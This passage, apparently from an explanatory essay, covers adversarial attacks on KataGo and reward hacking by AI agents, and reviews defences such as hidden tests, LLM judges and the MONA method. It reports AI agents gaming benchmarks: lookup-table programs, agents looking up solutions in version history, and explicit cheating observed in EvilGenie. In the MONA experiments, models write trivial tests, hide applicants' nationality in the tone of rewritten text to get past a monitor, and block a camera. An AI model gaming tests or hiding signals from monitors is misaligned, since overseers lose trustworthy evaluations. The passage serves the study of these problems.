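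The opponent does not play Go well, but it leads KataGo into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones around some of the opponent's, and the opponent then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the group. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

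An exact reward did not prevent this because training corrects the network only in positions that occur in self-play. If a certain kind of position decides one self-play game in 100,000, misjudging it barely raises the network's average error, and training has little evidence from which to correct the mistake. Against an opponent who can bring about that kind of position in nearly every game, the network will almost certainly lose, even though its average error in training is low.

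More search should help in principle, since a search that reached the end of every possible game would need no estimates. But KataGo still lost when it used enough search to play at a superhuman level. If a capture is 15 moves away and each move has 10 plausible answers, there are 10¹⁵ sequences to examine. A real search examines far fewer because it uses the network to choose which moves to consider. The same network misjudges the position, and averaging many of its estimates doesn't correct an error they all share.

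One defence is adversarial training, in which the program learns from games it loses to the attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained this way. Later training has made KataGo harder to beat with such attacks, but not immune. Training against known attacks corrects the program's play in the positions they lead to, but a new attack can exploit the same weakness through different positions. Defence is unlikely to be easier for language models, since Go has an exact reward and unlimited practice games.

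The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on when the exact rule applies. KataGo must commit to each move before the game ends and the rules determine the winner. AlphaProof can discard failed attempts, and Lean checks the finished proof before anyone relies on it, so a misjudged position may prevent AlphaProof from finding a proof but cannot make a false proof pass. A language model that answers without a checker is closer to KataGo's situation, even if its training used only exact rewards.

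### Hidden tests and repairs

Hidden tests are the simplest defence against incomplete rules, and they exposed the lookup table immediately. They work only as long as they don't influence the search. If developers use the tests to choose between programs, the tests become part of the reward, and the search can then exploit whatever they don't check.

Making the visible tests more thorough doesn't reliably shrink the gap. When Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, though that is a difference of only about three tests, because the task has just 11 held-out tests. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks. An agent can learn from additional tests what is missing and still be unable to build it.

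A hidden test also cannot distinguish an exploit from an honest failure. Telling them apart requires reading the program. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents opportunities to cheat and observed explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code. According to Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, it found that language model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. Using such a judge reintroduces a learned critic, but in a safer role, as long as its verdicts don't become part of the reward.

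The earlier study by the same group had the agent review its work for signs of cheating whenever the visible score improved, with mixed results. The share of improvements that failed the real test fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Developers usually repair the evaluator after they notice an exploit. Sakana AI's revised benchmark tests each kernel with different inputs and starting values. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from KernelBench's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common exploits and makes the tests more robust. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model's result on a programming benchmark jumped by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%, during reinforcement learning at the AI company Poolside. That result would have put it ahead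 of much larger models. The test environments still contained each project's full version history, where a model may be able to look up the solution.

The team found and closed this loophole easily, but the model's failure to improve on any other benchmark had been a clear warning. The false speedups of 50-fold or more were just as obvious. An exploit that raised a score by 2% might have gone unnoticed. The known exploits are therefore probably not typical, and the fact that developers fixed them easily is weak evidence that others would be easy to fix. NIST, the US standards institute, considers the problem especially acute for agents that can run code or use the internet, because these tools give them many ways to reach a goal.

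### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a defence that does not depend on noticing the exploit. They distinguish exploits that take a single step from those that take several, where an early step is useful only because it prepares a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds such plans because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. It chooses the step that maximises

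r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the step itself, r₂ and r₃ are expected rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of distant rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises only

r₁ + A

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

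In one experiment, a model writes tests for a programming task and then a program that has to pass them. Another model rewards the tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. Suppose thorough tests receive 0.95 and the program passes 60% of them, while trivial tests receive 0.90 and the program passes them all. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the fraction passed to the reward for the tests. This gives 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 for thorough tests and 0.90 + 1.00 = 1.90 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA uses only the reward for the tests, which is higher for the thorough ones.

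Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, in both ways. Under ordinary training it learned to write simple tests and poor programs that passed them. Under MONA it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. But MONA's advantage depends on the reward for the tests. If trivial tests had earned 0.96 in the example, because simple tests are easier to get right, MONA would have favoured them too.

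In the second experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, whereas the sign of the applicant's cash flow matches that decision only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. A Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable description, while an otherwise identical English applicant got a warning about the extremely low margin. Under MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model did about as well as possible without using it.

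The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality in the tone. The experiment shows that training can produce a hidden signal between two steps, but not that the penalty caused the model to hide the nationality.

The third experiment uses a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when the camera sees a block go in. An agent can block the camera with one block and then get both into the hole. This earns an extra point, so it raises the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 additional moves. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. With noise added to the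 overseer's judgements, the MONA agent had to optimise over more steps to solve the task reliably, but with the right number of steps it still solved it without blocking the camera.

The main drawback of MONA is that it also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo that human experts first took for a mistake. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient. They intend it for future systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test outputs. The lookup-table compiler would be such an exploit if the agent wrote it in one step.

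MONA is hard to combine with tree search, which uses rollouts to score a step by the results it leads to. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers also used results, replacing the overseer's judgement with the result that a frozen copy of the model reached from the rewritten application. The hidden signal came back, because a summary that misled the frozen copy in the right direction earned a higher reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explicitly exclude automatic step labels based on such results, including those of Math-Shepherd and AlphaMath.

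A critic trained on human judgements of single steps comes closer to what MONA requires. It would have to score each step without using the steps that follow it, so the search would lose the information about which steps led to a right answer, which is the reason to run it. The policy could still learn to write steps that the critic scores too highly, like the polite phrases that a PRM rewarded in place of mathematics.
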